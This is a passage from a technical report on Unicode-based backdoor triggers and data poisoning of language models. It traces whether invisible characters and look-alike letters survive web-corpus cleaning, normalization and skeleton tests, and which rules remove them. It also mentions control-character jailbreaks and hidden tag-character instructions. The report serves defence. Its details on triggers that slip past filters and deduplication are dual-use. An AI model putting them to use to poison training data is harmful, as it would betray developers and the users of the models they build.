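Security researchers have nevertheless reported since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions in Unicode Tags, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) used control and invisible characters to try to get seven open models past their safety rules. The success rate ranged from 4% for GPT-OSS-20B to 84% for a small DeepSeek model. Because models differ so much, Graves's figures may not apply to newer ones.

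### Tag characters in phishing mail

Criminals have since used the same Unicode Tags for a simpler purpose, to help phishing emails evade detection. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, report that when Microsoft began searching email for hidden instructions to AI assistants, it mostly found phishing messages that offered business loans. These messages used single tag characters to split words such as "fun‹U+E0020›ding" and contained no hidden instructions.

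Microsoft's search matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes reached 2.37 million on February 26, then fell about 80% by late March. The campaign almost stopped at weekends, and large-scale use of the tag characters ended after May 15.

A filter that looks for the exact word "funding" would miss it in these messages. A filter that uses a language model could also fail if its tokenizer splits the altered word into unfamiliar pieces. Microsoft's other protections, which include checks on the sender, the links and the visible text in an image of the message, still flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters.

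We can't tell much from that figure about how well the characters worked against any single filter, because Microsoft doesn't report how many messages a word filter missed, or how many it would have caught without the tag characters. Even a 1% miss rate would have let through almost 24,000 messages on the busiest day. The result shows that a system is less vulnerable to altered words if it also uses evidence other than the words.

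### Telling a learned trigger from confusion or decoding

Someone who finds that a strange character changes a model's output can run three tests. The table shows the usual results.

| Test | Backdoor | Confusion | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same input to a clean model | Effect disappears | Similar effect | Similar effect if the model can decode it |
| Put different characters in the same places | Effect usually disappears | Effect usually remains | Effect disappears or the message changes |
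| Put the original characters in unrelated texts | Same planted behaviour | Varied errors | Output follows the hidden message |

The clean model used for comparison needs the same instructions and tools as the suspect one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was about four times as likely to follow a hidden message when it could run Python. If only the suspect model had Python, a tester could mistake its ability to decode the message for a backdoor.

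The second test can fail if the tokenizer turns both the original character and its replacement into [UNK], so the tester should check that the two produce different tokens.

The third test is most useful when a model can give many different outputs. If a translator adds the same advertisement to unrelated sentences, confusion is a very unlikely cause. A spam filter has only two possible answers, so either confusion or a backdoor can make it pass every altered message. In that case, the comparison with the clean model is much stronger evidence.

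A model can also learn to respond to a character when no attacker intended it to. If a company trained a spam filter on millions of the loan emails, correctly labelled as phishing, the filter could learn to treat any tag character as a sign of phishing. It might then block a harmless email containing the Welsh flag emoji, which also uses tag characters. A control model trained without those emails would not react to the flag, so the company could mistake an ordinary learned association for a backdoor. To tell the difference, it would have to check whether the training examples containing tag characters are labelled correctly.

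## Whether poisoned text survives web-corpus cleaning

Developers clean web text mainly by discarding low-quality documents, and they change few characters in the documents they keep. A misspelling or look-alike letter therefore usually reaches the training set if its page does. Invisible characters are more likely to be lost, but most public pipelines do little to remove them.

### The stages of a public pipeline

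Much of the text in public training sets comes from Common Crawl, a free archive that regularly saves snapshots of a large part of the web. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how 96 of these snapshots became FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English text.

Cleaning removes a large share of the documents. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that an earlier pipeline discarded about half of all documents for not being in English, 24% of the rest for poor quality, and another 12% as duplicates. FineWeb had 36 trillion tokens after its language filter and first quality rules, 20 trillion after deduplication, and 15 trillion after further rules.

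The table separates the two ways a stage can stop a trigger.

| Stage | Can it remove the character? | Why might it discard the document? |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Some programs may delete invisible characters | The text is in a menu, footer or advertisement |
| Encoding repair | Yes, for some invisible characters | No reason |
| Language identification | No | Altered letters make the language hard to recognise |
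| Quality rules | No | Too few common words, or too many short or repeated lines |
| Quality scores | No | Altered words make the text look unusual |
| Deduplication | No | Another document is nearly the same |

None of these stages corrects spelling or turns a Cyrillic о into a Latin one.

Pipelines differ in the order of their cleaning steps. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection of European Portuguese text whose pipeline repairs encoding after the quality filters. A filter may therefore discard a page because of a character that encoding repair would have deleted.

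### Text extraction

Common Crawl supplies each page both as full HTML and as plain text. Many developers start from the plain text, but FineWeb's developers found that it contained too much boilerplate and too many menus. They instead used trafilatura, a program that extracts a page's main content from the HTML. A poisoned sentence in a page footer might therefore reach a collection built from the plain text but be missing from FineWeb.

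The character also has to survive publication on a website. In their work on document marks, Li and colleagues tested this with the same 130 invisible characters they ran through the tokenizers. They put the characters in posts, articles and files on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, then copied the text from the screen and inspected each page's source. They recovered all 130 from all four sites.

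In the page source, Reddit replaced all 130 characters with escape codes, and LinkedIn replaced 105. An escape code is a visible string that stands for a character, such as `&#8203;` for the zero-width space. Programs that read HTML normally convert these codes back to the original characters. If an extractor doesn't recognise a code, the training text contains the visible string, and a model trained on it would learn a different trigger.

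An extractor may also delete invisible characters on purpose. Python's standard test for printable characters rejects the zero-width space and every other format character, so a program that keeps only printable text would remove them all. A developer can check for this by running a test page that contains a zero-width space through the same version of the extractor.

PDFs preserve far fewer of these invisible characters than web pages do, so an attacker who wants to use them has a much better chance with a web page. Li and colleagues created a PDF with one common Python library and extracted its text with another. They recovered 20 of the 130 characters when the PDF used the font DejaVu Sans and only two when it used Helvetica. Copying the text by hand preserved 20 characters in Evince and Gmail's viewer, 19 in Chrome, six in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox.

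### Encoding repair

Software sometimes decodes text with the wrong character set, turning "café" into "cafÃ©". The program ftfy repairs this damage and also deletes some characters that have no visible effect. According to ftfy's *“Fixer” functions* page, the deleted characters include the byte order mark (U+FEFF) and six obsolete Arabic controls (U+206A to U+206F). An older version of the page shows that ftfy also deletes most ASCII control codes, such as the bell.

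ftfy keeps the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, the directional marks and overrides, and the tag characters, because ordinary text needs them. It doesn't delete the zero-width space either, so a corpus cleaned with ftfy can still contain invisible triggers.

By default, ftfy also replaces fullwidth Latin letters, the wide forms used alongside Chinese and Japanese, with ordinary ones. This would remove a fullwidth "o" used as a trigger but leave the Cyrillic "о" unchanged.

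Which characters survive cleaning depends on the program's settings as well as the program itself. NVIDIA's *modifiers.unicode_reformatter*, part of the documentation for a data-cleaning toolkit, describes a tool that runs ftfy with different defaults. It still deletes control characters but leaves fullwidth letters unchanged.

*The FineWeb Datasets* doesn't mention encoding repair among the steps used to build FineWeb, an English collection. Its successor, FineWeb2, covers other languages, and its developers applied ftfy, a tool that repairs encoding errors, according to the project's description, *fineweb 2*. Results for FineWeb may therefore not apply to FineWeb2.

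### Language identification

FineWeb keeps a page only if the fastText language identifier scores it at least 0.65 for English. *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that most identifiers used at this scale are simple models based on short character sequences, because larger models would be too slow and expensive.

Changing one letter makes almost no difference to a model that reads text as overlapping three-character sequences. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters, including spaces, and so about 3,000 of these sequences. Replacing one letter changes three of them, or 0.1%.

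Replacing many letters with look-alikes can make language identifiers perform much worse. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, randomly replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic or Greek look-alikes in English, Czech and Slovak sentences and tested four language identifiers. All four had been almost perfect on the original sentences. On the altered ones, most kept an F1 score above 0.9 for Czech and Slovak, but OpenLID's score fell to 0.54 for English.

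Spaces between letters were much more damaging. FastText's F1 score fell to 0.12, and the other three scored zero. Some clean-up programs turn zero-width spaces into ordinary ones, so if an attacker put a zero-width space between every two letters and such a program ran first, the language filter would probably discard the page. A single zero-width space in one word would leave the rest of the page intact.

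These tests used sentences of about 15 words, which give a language identifier much less evidence than a whole web page. They also measured whether the identifier chose the right language, but a pipeline also requires a minimum score. FineWeb2 sets that minimum separately for each language, between 0.3 and 0.9, so the same number of altered letters could exclude a page in one language but not in another.

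### Quality rules and quality scores

Quality rules check simple features of a document, such as its number of words, their average length and the share of lines that end in punctuation. Many pipelines also require at least two very common words, such as "the" and "of" in English. A page with one "moive" or one Cyrillic о is as likely to pass these rules as the unaltered page.

Even Li and colleagues' marks, four invisible characters after about every eighth word, change the counts only slightly. They add half a character to the average word length if the program counts them.

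Where an invisible character appears can matter more than how many there are. C4, an older web corpus, dropped every line that didn't end in punctuation. If a zero-width space follows the full stop, the filter may miss the full stop and drop the line. FineWeb's developers rejected this rule because it removed around 30% of all tokens. They instead discard a document if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, so a hidden character at the end of one line would rarely cause a document to be discarded.

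Look-alike letters can also help a page get through cleaning. C4 dropped lines that mentioned "javascript", and a simple search for that word would miss it if one "a" were Cyrillic.

Some pipelines use a language model to score quality. CCNet, for example, keeps text that has low perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss per token) under a small model trained on Wikipedia. If a 500-token page has an average loss of 5 per token, and an altered word turns one of those tokens into three with a loss of 12 each, the page's perplexity rises by about 4%. With 20 such words, it more than doubles. A short trigger could therefore pass a filter that would reject a heavily altered page.

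FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational value. Its developers had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings, and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. If poisoned pages scored like the rest, an attacker would need about 11 times as many to get the same number into FineWeb-Edu as into FineWeb.

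A quality model's tokenizer may remove the trigger before the model scores the page. BERT's tokenizer, with its standard clean-up, deletes zero-width spaces, so a page with one gets the same score as the page without it.

The rest of the poisoned text may be easier to catch than the trigger. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents ended in random tokens, which should score badly on any measure of predictability. A false statement in fluent English would be much harder to filter out.

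### Deduplication

Attackers can save effort by copying one page many times, but deduplication limits this. FineWeb uses MinHash, a method that finds documents with many of the same five-word sequences. It reduces each document to 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. If s is the share of five-word sequences that two documents have in common, the chance that they count as duplicates is

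$$P = 1-\left(1-s^{8}\right)^{14}$$

Two pages have a 5% chance of counting as duplicates when their similarity, s, is 0.5, and a 77% chance when s is 0.75. Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word page alters five of its 496 five-word sequences, so s is 0.98 and the original and altered pages almost certainly count as duplicates. The program keeps one of them at random, which may be the clean one.

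CCNet and the public text collection Dolma both deduplicate by looking for exact copies of paragraphs. A copied paragraph with one invisible character added therefore passes as new text unless the program deletes such characters before comparing.

A model can train on the same page several times even after deduplication. FineWeb's developers deduplicated each snapshot separately because deduplicating across all of them kept poorer text from the older ones. A page that stays online can therefore enter the collection once for every snapshot that includes it. FineWeb2 deduplicates each language across all snapshots but then repeats some documents up to ten times. The number of repeats depends on how many copies of the document it found and how often its filters discarded documents with that many copies. Counting distinct poisoned pages to estimate the risk may therefore underestimate how often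 a model trains on them.

### A test of six pipelines

Li and colleagues tested whether the cleaning steps for C4, CCNet, the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb remove invisible characters. They took a sentence from their marked data, replaced its invisible characters with each of 130 invisible characters in turn, and ran the results through all six pipelines. Only the Pile's pipeline deleted any, removing U+FEFF and the six characters from U+206A to U+206F, all of which ftfy deletes.

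Li and colleagues reconstructed the pipelines, using the official code where they could, adapting it where necessary, and writing missing parts from the published descriptions. They started from sentences rather than web pages, so the results may not cover deletions during text extraction.

Some pipelines might give marked text a lower quality score and drop the whole document. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but don't report how often it would happen. They welcome it for owners who want to keep their documents out of training, but an attacker would lose a poisoned example.

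AI companies don't publish the exact cleaning steps they use for their own models. Deleting all zero-width characters takes one short command, so a company may already do it, but we can't determine this from the public pipelines.

Li and colleagues also made more general changes to 2,000 documents, without targeting the marks. The table shows how many marks remained detectable. The look-alike marks come from an earlier method that replaces letters throughout a document.

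| Change to the text | Invisible marks remaining | Look-alike marks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercasing | 100% | 0% |
| Random typos | 100% | 0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 99.9% | 90.7% |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Repeating or deleting tokens | 58.4% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing with a model | 0% | 0% |
| Translating into another language and back | 0% | 0% |

A trigger made of one look-alike letter should survive cleaning better than these marks. Lowercasing turns a Greek capital Α into α, which breaks a pattern that includes capitals, but it leaves a lowercase Cyrillic о unchanged.

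Paraphrasing and translation removed every mark because a model rewrote the text in ordinary characters. Either method would probably remove most character triggers too, but Li and colleagues argue that rewriting a whole training set would take a lot of computing and make the data worse.

### Marking documents with look-alike letters

The look-alike marks in that comparison come from Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. They wanted authors to be able to show that a company had used their documents in pretraining, the first and largest round of training. Because they trained models from scratch, their experiments also provide evidence on whether pretraining can teach a model an unusual pattern of look-alikes.

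The method uses 28 substitutions, such as a Cyrillic а for "a" and a Greek omicron for "o", that look identical in Arial and Consolas. In the simpler version, an owner randomly picks which of the 28 to use and applies them to every document. In the stronger version, the owner makes a separate random choice for each distinct word, so "movie" is always altered the same way, but "good" may have different substitutions.

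To test a model, the owner measures its loss on the marked text and on the same text with other random choices. A model that never trained on the documents should find all the versions about equally surprising. The strength of the evidence is

$$Z = \frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where T is the loss on the real mark, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the alternatives. A score of −2 or below would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

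Wei and colleagues trained models with 70 million parameters on 100 million tokens from the Pile in a single pass, marking between one and 1,024 documents. To study the effect of length, they used a different mark, a visible string of 10 to 80 random characters at the end of each marked document. The model's loss on the string fell as more documents contained it, but fell little further after about 200 documents. Longer strings gave stronger evidence because an average over more tokens varies less by chance. The stronger look-alike mark was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters.

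The marks became harder to detect as the training set grew, but remained strong if the model grew too. As the training set grew to 12 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model's loss on a marked string rose steadily, while the 410-million-parameter model's loss was almost unaffected. Look-alike marks showed the same trend but were weaker. This is a partial exception to Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, since the share clearly mattered for the small model.

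Wei and colleagues added these marks to text that the Pile's developers had already cleaned, so none of the marks had to survive cleaning. On average, 2.5 letters in each distinct word had a possible substitute, and the method replaced about half of them. A web page with that many foreign letters might fail the language filter. A lower loss is a much weaker effect than a backdoor, which has to change what the model does.

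Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that others had trained. They couldn't add marks to its training data, so they used hashes, long strings of apparently random digits and letters that programmers post on the question site Stack Exchange. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the data. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, gave a Z-score below −10 after only 12 occurrences.

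This result suggests that a large model can learn a rare string from a few pages among hundreds of billions of tokens. It doesn't show that BLOOM learned look-alike letters, because hashes consist of visible ASCII characters. The count is approximate, since one document can contain the same hash many times.

Look-alike marks also become harder to detect when several owners use them. Most words have only a few possible altered spellings, so training on one owner's documents teaches the model some of the alternative spellings that another owner's mark is compared with. Wei and colleagues found that the evidence weakened as they added up to 16 marks. Li and colleagues later tried 50 and got Z-scores of about −0.1 to −0.6, too weak to detect the marks. Li and colleagues' own invisible marks still worked under the same conditions, but the comparison slightly favours their method because they designed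 it for fine-tuning, while Wei and colleagues designed theirs for pretraining.

An attacker with one look-alike trigger could face a different form of this problem. If many unrelated pages contained the same altered word without the output the attacker wants, they would act as clean examples and weaken the backdoor.

### Look-alikes already in ordinary text

Some ordinary collections contain many words with look-alike letters from another alphabet. Uzbek is moving from the Cyrillic to the Latin alphabet, and official documents often use both on the same page. In *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026) examined 5,204 lines from scanned technical reports and found 359 places where the OCR output had look-alikes from the wrong alphabet, about one for every 14 lines. These errors were nearly five times as frequent on pages that mixed the alphabets.

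In 32 of the 359 cases, a whole word was in the wrong alphabet. A program that looks for mixed alphabets inside a word would miss these. It would also raise many false alarms, because mixed strings are ordinary in Uzbek text, as Ochilov and colleagues note.

A developer who tests a repair tool only on artificially inserted look-alikes could greatly overestimate how well it repairs real errors. A program with fixed rules corrected 99.3% of the look-alikes that the researchers had inserted, but only 7.2% of those in the real scans. A model trained to imitate the real errors corrected 91.3% and introduced 84 new errors. Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, corrected 52.4% and introduced 1,132, partly by changing technical codes that were already correct.

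People also use special letters for style on social media. Di Cristofaro studied 2022 Instagram posts from 13 fashion brands and found words written in decorative letters that Unicode classes as mathematical symbols. These letters look different from normal ones but can become the same unusual tokens as the random substitutes in the 2021 attack on a comment filter.

The software used to study a corpus may hide unusual Unicode characters. Di Cristofaro made a test file of 8,160 characters, including many variants of Latin letters, and loaded it into three text-analysis programs. One of them, AntConc, missed 5,684 characters, although its settings can affect this number. A program that lists code points is therefore a better tool for finding these characters than one that counts words.

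### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data often skips most of these stages. A contractor may deliver examples as plain text, so developers don't need to extract text from web pages or identify the language. Some developers check the examples by hand, and others don't check them at all. A reviewer reading them on a screen would catch a false label or an odd answer but wouldn't see a zero-width space.

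These datasets are small enough to allow a better check. A program can list and count every distinct code point in 1,000 documents in a few seconds. In an English dataset, the list will usually be short enough for a person to read, and a zero-width space or a lone Cyrillic letter will stand out. The same list for 15 trillion tokens of web text would include many characters from legitimate foreign words, emoji and formulas. The developer would have to search for unusual combinations, such as a Cyrillic letter between two Latin ones, and would find accidental examples as well as planted ones.

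## What Unicode normalization removes and what it leaves

Developers who want to repair characters instead of discarding whole documents can use Unicode normalization, a set of standard procedures for rewriting equivalent character sequences into one form. The strongest of these convert a fullwidth or mathematical "o" to an ordinary one, but none changes the Cyrillic "о" or removes the zero-width space.

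### Two kinds of equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. For example, ö can be one code point (U+00F6) or an o followed by a combining diaeresis (U+0308). Two single characters can also be canonically equivalent, such as the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega.

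Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that have the same basic identity but may look or behave differently. Under it, the fullwidth ｏ and the mathematical bold 𝐨 are both equivalent to o, a no-break space is equivalent to an ordinary space, and ¼ is equivalent to a 1 and a 4 with a fraction slash between them.

Neither kind covers letters that only look alike. The Latin o and the Cyrillic о are different abstract characters, so normalization never merges them. In *Stringalign*, Moe and Roald (2026) warn researchers who compare transcriptions by computer about this limit.

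### The four normalization forms

A normalization program first breaks each character into its parts, then sorts combining marks into a fixed order. Two of the four forms stop there, and the other two recombine the parts into single characters where possible. The K in a form's name stands for compatibility.

| Form | Equivalence used | Recombines parts | Result for ö | Result for 𝐨 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
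| NFD | Canonical | No | o + U+0308 | 𝐨 |
| NFC | Canonical | Yes | ö | 𝐨 |
| NFKD | Compatibility | No | o + U+0308 | o |
| NFKC | Compatibility | Yes | ö | o |

In an example from Moe and Roald, the old-fashioned long s (ſ) is followed by a combining dot below. NFC leaves the pair unchanged. NFKC replaces ſ with s, then combines the s and the dot into ṣ (U+1E63).

A q with one dot above and one below looks the same whichever dot is stored first, so an attacker could use the unusual order as an invisible trigger. All four Unicode normalization forms remove this trigger by putting the dots in the same order.

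No Unicode normalization form changes text made up entirely of ASCII characters. Normalization therefore can't correct a misspelling such as "moive", but it also leaves ordinary English and most program code unchanged.

The Unicode Consortium guarantees that later versions of Unicode will not change the normalized form of existing characters. But software with older Unicode data treats newer characters, such as a mathematical-style letter added last year, as unassigned code points and leaves them unchanged.

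This may have happened in SketchEngine, a text-analysis program that applies NFKC. Di Cristofaro found that it failed to normalize three styled forms of c and q. Outdated data is a likelier explanation than Di Cristofaro's, which was that the developers had excluded them deliberately. Unicode added all three in 2021, and the program also failed to recognise any emoji from version 13.1 (2020) onwards.

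### Which triggers each transformation removes

The table shows how five transformations affect altered versions of "movie" and, for one kind of accent, "café". "Restored" means the result matches the clean word.

NFKC_Casefold is a Unicode operation that applies NFKC, removes differences between capital and lowercase letters (case folding), and deletes default ignorable characters. "Delete Cf" removes every character in the format category. The last column shows whether the altered and clean words match under Unicode's test for look-alike strings, which compares simplified versions called skeletons.

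| Trigger | Stored text | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Delete Cf | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | moive | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Differ |
| Cyrillic о | m‹U+043E›vie | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Match |
| Fullwidth letter | m‹U+FF4F›vie | Unchanged | Restored | Restored | Unchanged | Match |
| Mathematical letter | m‹U+1D428›vie | Unchanged | Restored | Restored | Unchanged | Match |
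| Combining accent added to a word | mo‹U+0308›vie | mövie | mövie | mövie | Unchanged | Differ |
| Correct accent, stored separately | cafe‹U+0301› | Restored | Restored | Restored | Unchanged | Match |
| Zero-width space | mo‹U+200B›vie | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored | Restored | Match |
| Variation selector | mo‹U+FE0F›vie | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored | Unchanged | Match |
| Tag character | mo‹U+E0020›vie | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored | Restored | Match |
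| Override at the end | movie‹U+202E› | Unchanged | Unchanged | Restored | Restored | Match |
| Override before reversed letters | ‹U+202E›eivom | Unchanged | Unchanged | eivom | eivom | Match |

NFC removes only one of these triggers, the separately stored accent. The World Wide Web Consortium recommends NFC for all web content, and much text already conforms to it. A data-cleaning pipeline that applies "Unicode normalization" may therefore do almost nothing against character triggers if it uses NFC.

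NFKC removes more, but it still misses many look-alikes. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo examined 1,402 characters that the Unicode Consortium lists as resembling a Latin letter or digit. NFKC followed by lowercasing turned 797 of them into plain ASCII. The other 605, including the Cyrillic а and the Greek omicron, remained non-ASCII.

Normalization can also change a trigger without removing it. NFC combines the added accent and its letter into a single character, but "mövie" still differs from "movie", and a model can learn the difference. NFKC would turn the half-width Japanese full stops that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger into ordinary Japanese full stops. Ten of those in a row are still unusual, so a developer who normalized both the training text and the inputs could leave the backdoor working.

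Similarly, deleting the override in the last row leaves the reversed letters "eivom", which are now visibly wrong but still produce distinctive tokens.

### The skeleton algorithm

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) explains how to test whether two strings look alike. The test is mainly for names, such as usernames and web addresses, where a look-alike could help someone impersonate a bank. A program converts both strings to skeletons and treats the strings as confusable if their skeletons are identical.

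The conversion uses a data file, confusables.txt, which maps characters to a prototype, one or more characters that represent everything with that shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic с is the Latin c, and the prototype of œ is "oe". A character that isn't in the file is its own prototype.

Suppose "movie" contains both a Cyrillic о and a zero-width space, so that the stored text is "m‹U+043E›‹U+200B›vie". The program converts it as follows:

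1. It puts the characters in the order in which they appear on screen. There are no directional controls or right-to-left letters here, so nothing moves.
2. It applies NFD, which changes nothing.
3. It deletes default ignorable characters, leaving "m‹U+043E›vie".
4. It replaces each character with its prototype. The Cyrillic о becomes a Latin o and the m becomes "rn", because the two letters together resemble an m. The result is "rnovie".
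5. It applies NFD again, which changes nothing.

The clean word "movie" also becomes "rnovie", so the program reports a match.

The reordering in the first step lets the test recognise "‹U+202E›eivom" as a look-alike of "movie". The Unicode Consortium allows programs to save time by skipping this step if the text is meant to read from left to right and contains no letters from right-to-left scripts. Taken literally, this shortcut misses the example, because all five letters are Latin and only the override reverses them. A developer who uses the shortcut should first check for directional controls.

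### Why skeletons should not replace the text

Converting all training text and inputs to skeletons would remove most of the triggers in the table, but it would also damage ordinary writing. "Modem" and "modern", when written in lowercase, both become "rnodern". Capital I and the digit 1 both become a lowercase l, and 0 becomes a capital O, so "In 2010" turns into "ln 2OlO". The Russian word сор ("rubbish") becomes the English word "cop".

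The Unicode Consortium warns developers not to normalize names with its look-alike mapping or show the resulting skeletons to users. Skeletons may also change in later versions, so anyone who stores them has to recalculate them after an update.

Even programs that use the mapping as intended may need to adjust it. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo reports that the chat server Ergo drops the rule that turns m into "rn" because it causes too many false matches. The developer of the security library libu8ident makes at least 19 exceptions for ASCII and Greek characters.

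The confusables mapping sometimes gives a different result from NFKC because it is based on what a character looks like, while NFKC is based on what the character represents. Old books print "Congress" as "Congreſs". NFKC correctly changes the long s to s, but the mapping changes it to f. paultendo found 31 such conflicts, most of them involving styled versions of I, 0 and 1. Running NFKC first avoids these errors, but the mapping still changes ordinary digits in "2010".

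The list is also incomplete. Deng and colleagues note that it underrepresents Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo found that almost half of the missing Latin look-alikes (377) resemble l, i or j. One of them, U+A7FE, is almost identical to a lowercase l in the Geneva font.

A defender can still use skeletons to find and repair suspicious words. If a word contains a character from outside the expected alphabet, a program can look for a dictionary word with the same skeleton. For "mоvie" with a Cyrillic о, it would find "movie" and could replace only that letter. The program would not change "modem" or "2010" because it only checks words with unexpected characters.

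### Words that mix scripts

Another test looks for strings that mix scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic. Unicode records the scripts in which each character is used. The test finds the scripts that all the characters in a string have in common:

$$R(s)=\bigcap_{c\in s} A(c)$$

Here A(c) is the set of scripts for the character c, and R(s) is the set of scripts shared by every character in the string s. If R(s) is empty, the string is mixed. A "movie" spelled with a Cyrillic о is mixed because no script contains both that letter and the Latin m.

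The sets also include writing systems that normally combine scripts. Japanese uses Chinese characters and two kinds of syllable signs, so a Japanese word can contain all three and still pass. Punctuation, digits and other shared characters count as belonging to every script.

The Cyrillic о is the only trigger in the table that this test catches. A fullwidth o passes because Unicode classifies it as Latin. Mathematical letters, combining accents and the invisible characters also pass because they count as shared between scripts. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, "Circle" passes even though every letter is a mathematical symbol.

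An attacker can also escape the test by replacing every letter in a word. The Consortium's example is "scope", which looks the same in Cyrillic (ѕсоре). "Space" and "happy" would also work, but "movie" would be harder because common Cyrillic letters include close matches for o, i and e but not for m or v. The Latin and Cyrillic o were pixel-identical in 44 of the 61 fonts in which paultendo compared them.

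The Unicode Consortium warns that flagging every word with a look-alike in another script would catch many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. It suggests also considering the context. For example, "circle" is a reasonable name in a web address ending in .com. Its Cyrillic look-alike would be suspicious there but reasonable before .рф, the Russian ending.

Neighbouring words can provide the same kind of context in running text. A "scope" written in Cyrillic letters between two English words is worth checking, especially if it isn't a real Russian word. The test also has to run on one word at a time, because an English sentence that quotes Russian legitimately mixes scripts.

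Some legitimate names mix scripts, such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE", so the Unicode Consortium defines several levels of strictness for mixing scripts. One useful compromise accepts Latin together with one other widely used script, unless that script is Cyrillic or Greek, which supply many of the best look-alikes. This would allow a product name that combines English and Thai.

### The damage to legitimate text

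Stronger transformations remove more triggers, but they also remove distinctions that readers and writers need. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Di Cristofaro reports that NFKC reduced a test file of 8,160 different characters, all Latin or shared between scripts, to 5,850 different characters.

NFKC does its most obvious damage in mathematics. It turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25, and "1¼ cups" into "11⁄4 cups", which a model could read as eleven quarters. It also merges mathematical letters that stand for different quantities in the same formula. paultendo reports that the designers of the programming language Rust chose NFC for variable names partly because mathematicians use two forms of the Greek letter pi as separate symbols.

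NFKC also changes some emoji. Di Cristofaro counted 31, including the trademark sign, which becomes the letters TM. Di Cristofaro avoided this by replacing emoji with their official names before normalizing, and kept the original spelling of altered words in separate annotations. A company could do the same for training data if it needed to recover the source text.

Deleting invisible characters does more harm to emoji. The black bird emoji consists of a bird, a zero-width joiner and a black square, so without the joiner it becomes a bird followed by a square. The face with spiral eyes becomes two separate emoji, a face with crossed-out eyes and a dizzy symbol. Without its tag characters, the Scottish flag becomes a plain black flag.

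Deletion can also change the meaning of Persian words or misspell Malayalam and Sinhala ones, because these languages need the zero-width joiner or non-joiner. The Unicode Consortium's more precise rule for names permits a non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, the rule permits either character after a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel, if the surrounding letters meet certain conditions.

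A filter based on this rule would delete a non-joiner from "movie" but keep one in the Persian word for "a letter". It would need a separate exception for emoji, which the rule doesn't cover. It would still allow some triggers, because in Tamil, for instance, most of the sequences the rule permits look the same with or without the invisible character.

Case folding helps a search engine match "movie" to "Movie", but it also turns "US" into "us" and removes the capitals from names. A model trained only on folded text would have no examples of normal capitalisation. NFKC_Casefold is therefore better for making a temporary copy to check than for preparing training text.

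Removing all accents would turn "mövie" back into "movie", but it would also turn the German schön ("beautiful") into schon ("already"). A defender can safely remove only the accents that don't belong in a word, and needs a dictionary to identify them.

### A rule for each trigger

No single transformation safely removes every trigger, so a defender needs separate rules. The table assumes mainly English text that may contain other languages.

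| Trigger | What to do | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Use a spelling corrector | Names, code and deliberate spellings |
| Cyrillic or Greek look-alike | Flag words that mix the script with Latin, and whole words that match an English word's skeleton | Real foreign words and known brand names |
| Fullwidth letter | Apply NFKC to that letter | Fullwidth text in Chinese or Japanese, if its style matters |
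| Mathematical letter | Apply NFKC if the letter is in an ordinary word | Letters in formulas |
| Separately stored accent | Apply NFC to the whole text | Nothing, because NFC preserves the appearance |
| Accent that doesn't belong | Check the word in a dictionary | Foreign words and names |
| Zero-width space | Delete it between Latin letters | Line-break marks in scripts such as Thai and Khmer |
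| Joiner or non-joiner | Delete it between Latin letters | Emoji sequences and the contexts permitted for Persian and Indic scripts |
| Variation selector | Delete it after a Latin letter | Recognised combinations with emoji and other characters |
| Tag character | Delete it outside a flag emoji | Complete flag sequences |
| Directional control | Delete marks that have no effect, and hold text with an override for review | Controls that Arabic or Hebrew text needs |

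Directional overrides need review because deleting one may leave reversed letters behind. The Unicode Consortium's stricter rules for the display name in an email address forbid overrides and similar controls, but allow three simple directional marks. They also forbid more than four non-spacing marks in a row, or two identical ones together. Variation selectors are non-spacing marks, like combining accents, so these limits would also catch long runs of them, but not a single selector used as a trigger.

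## Where sanitization must be applied and what it costs

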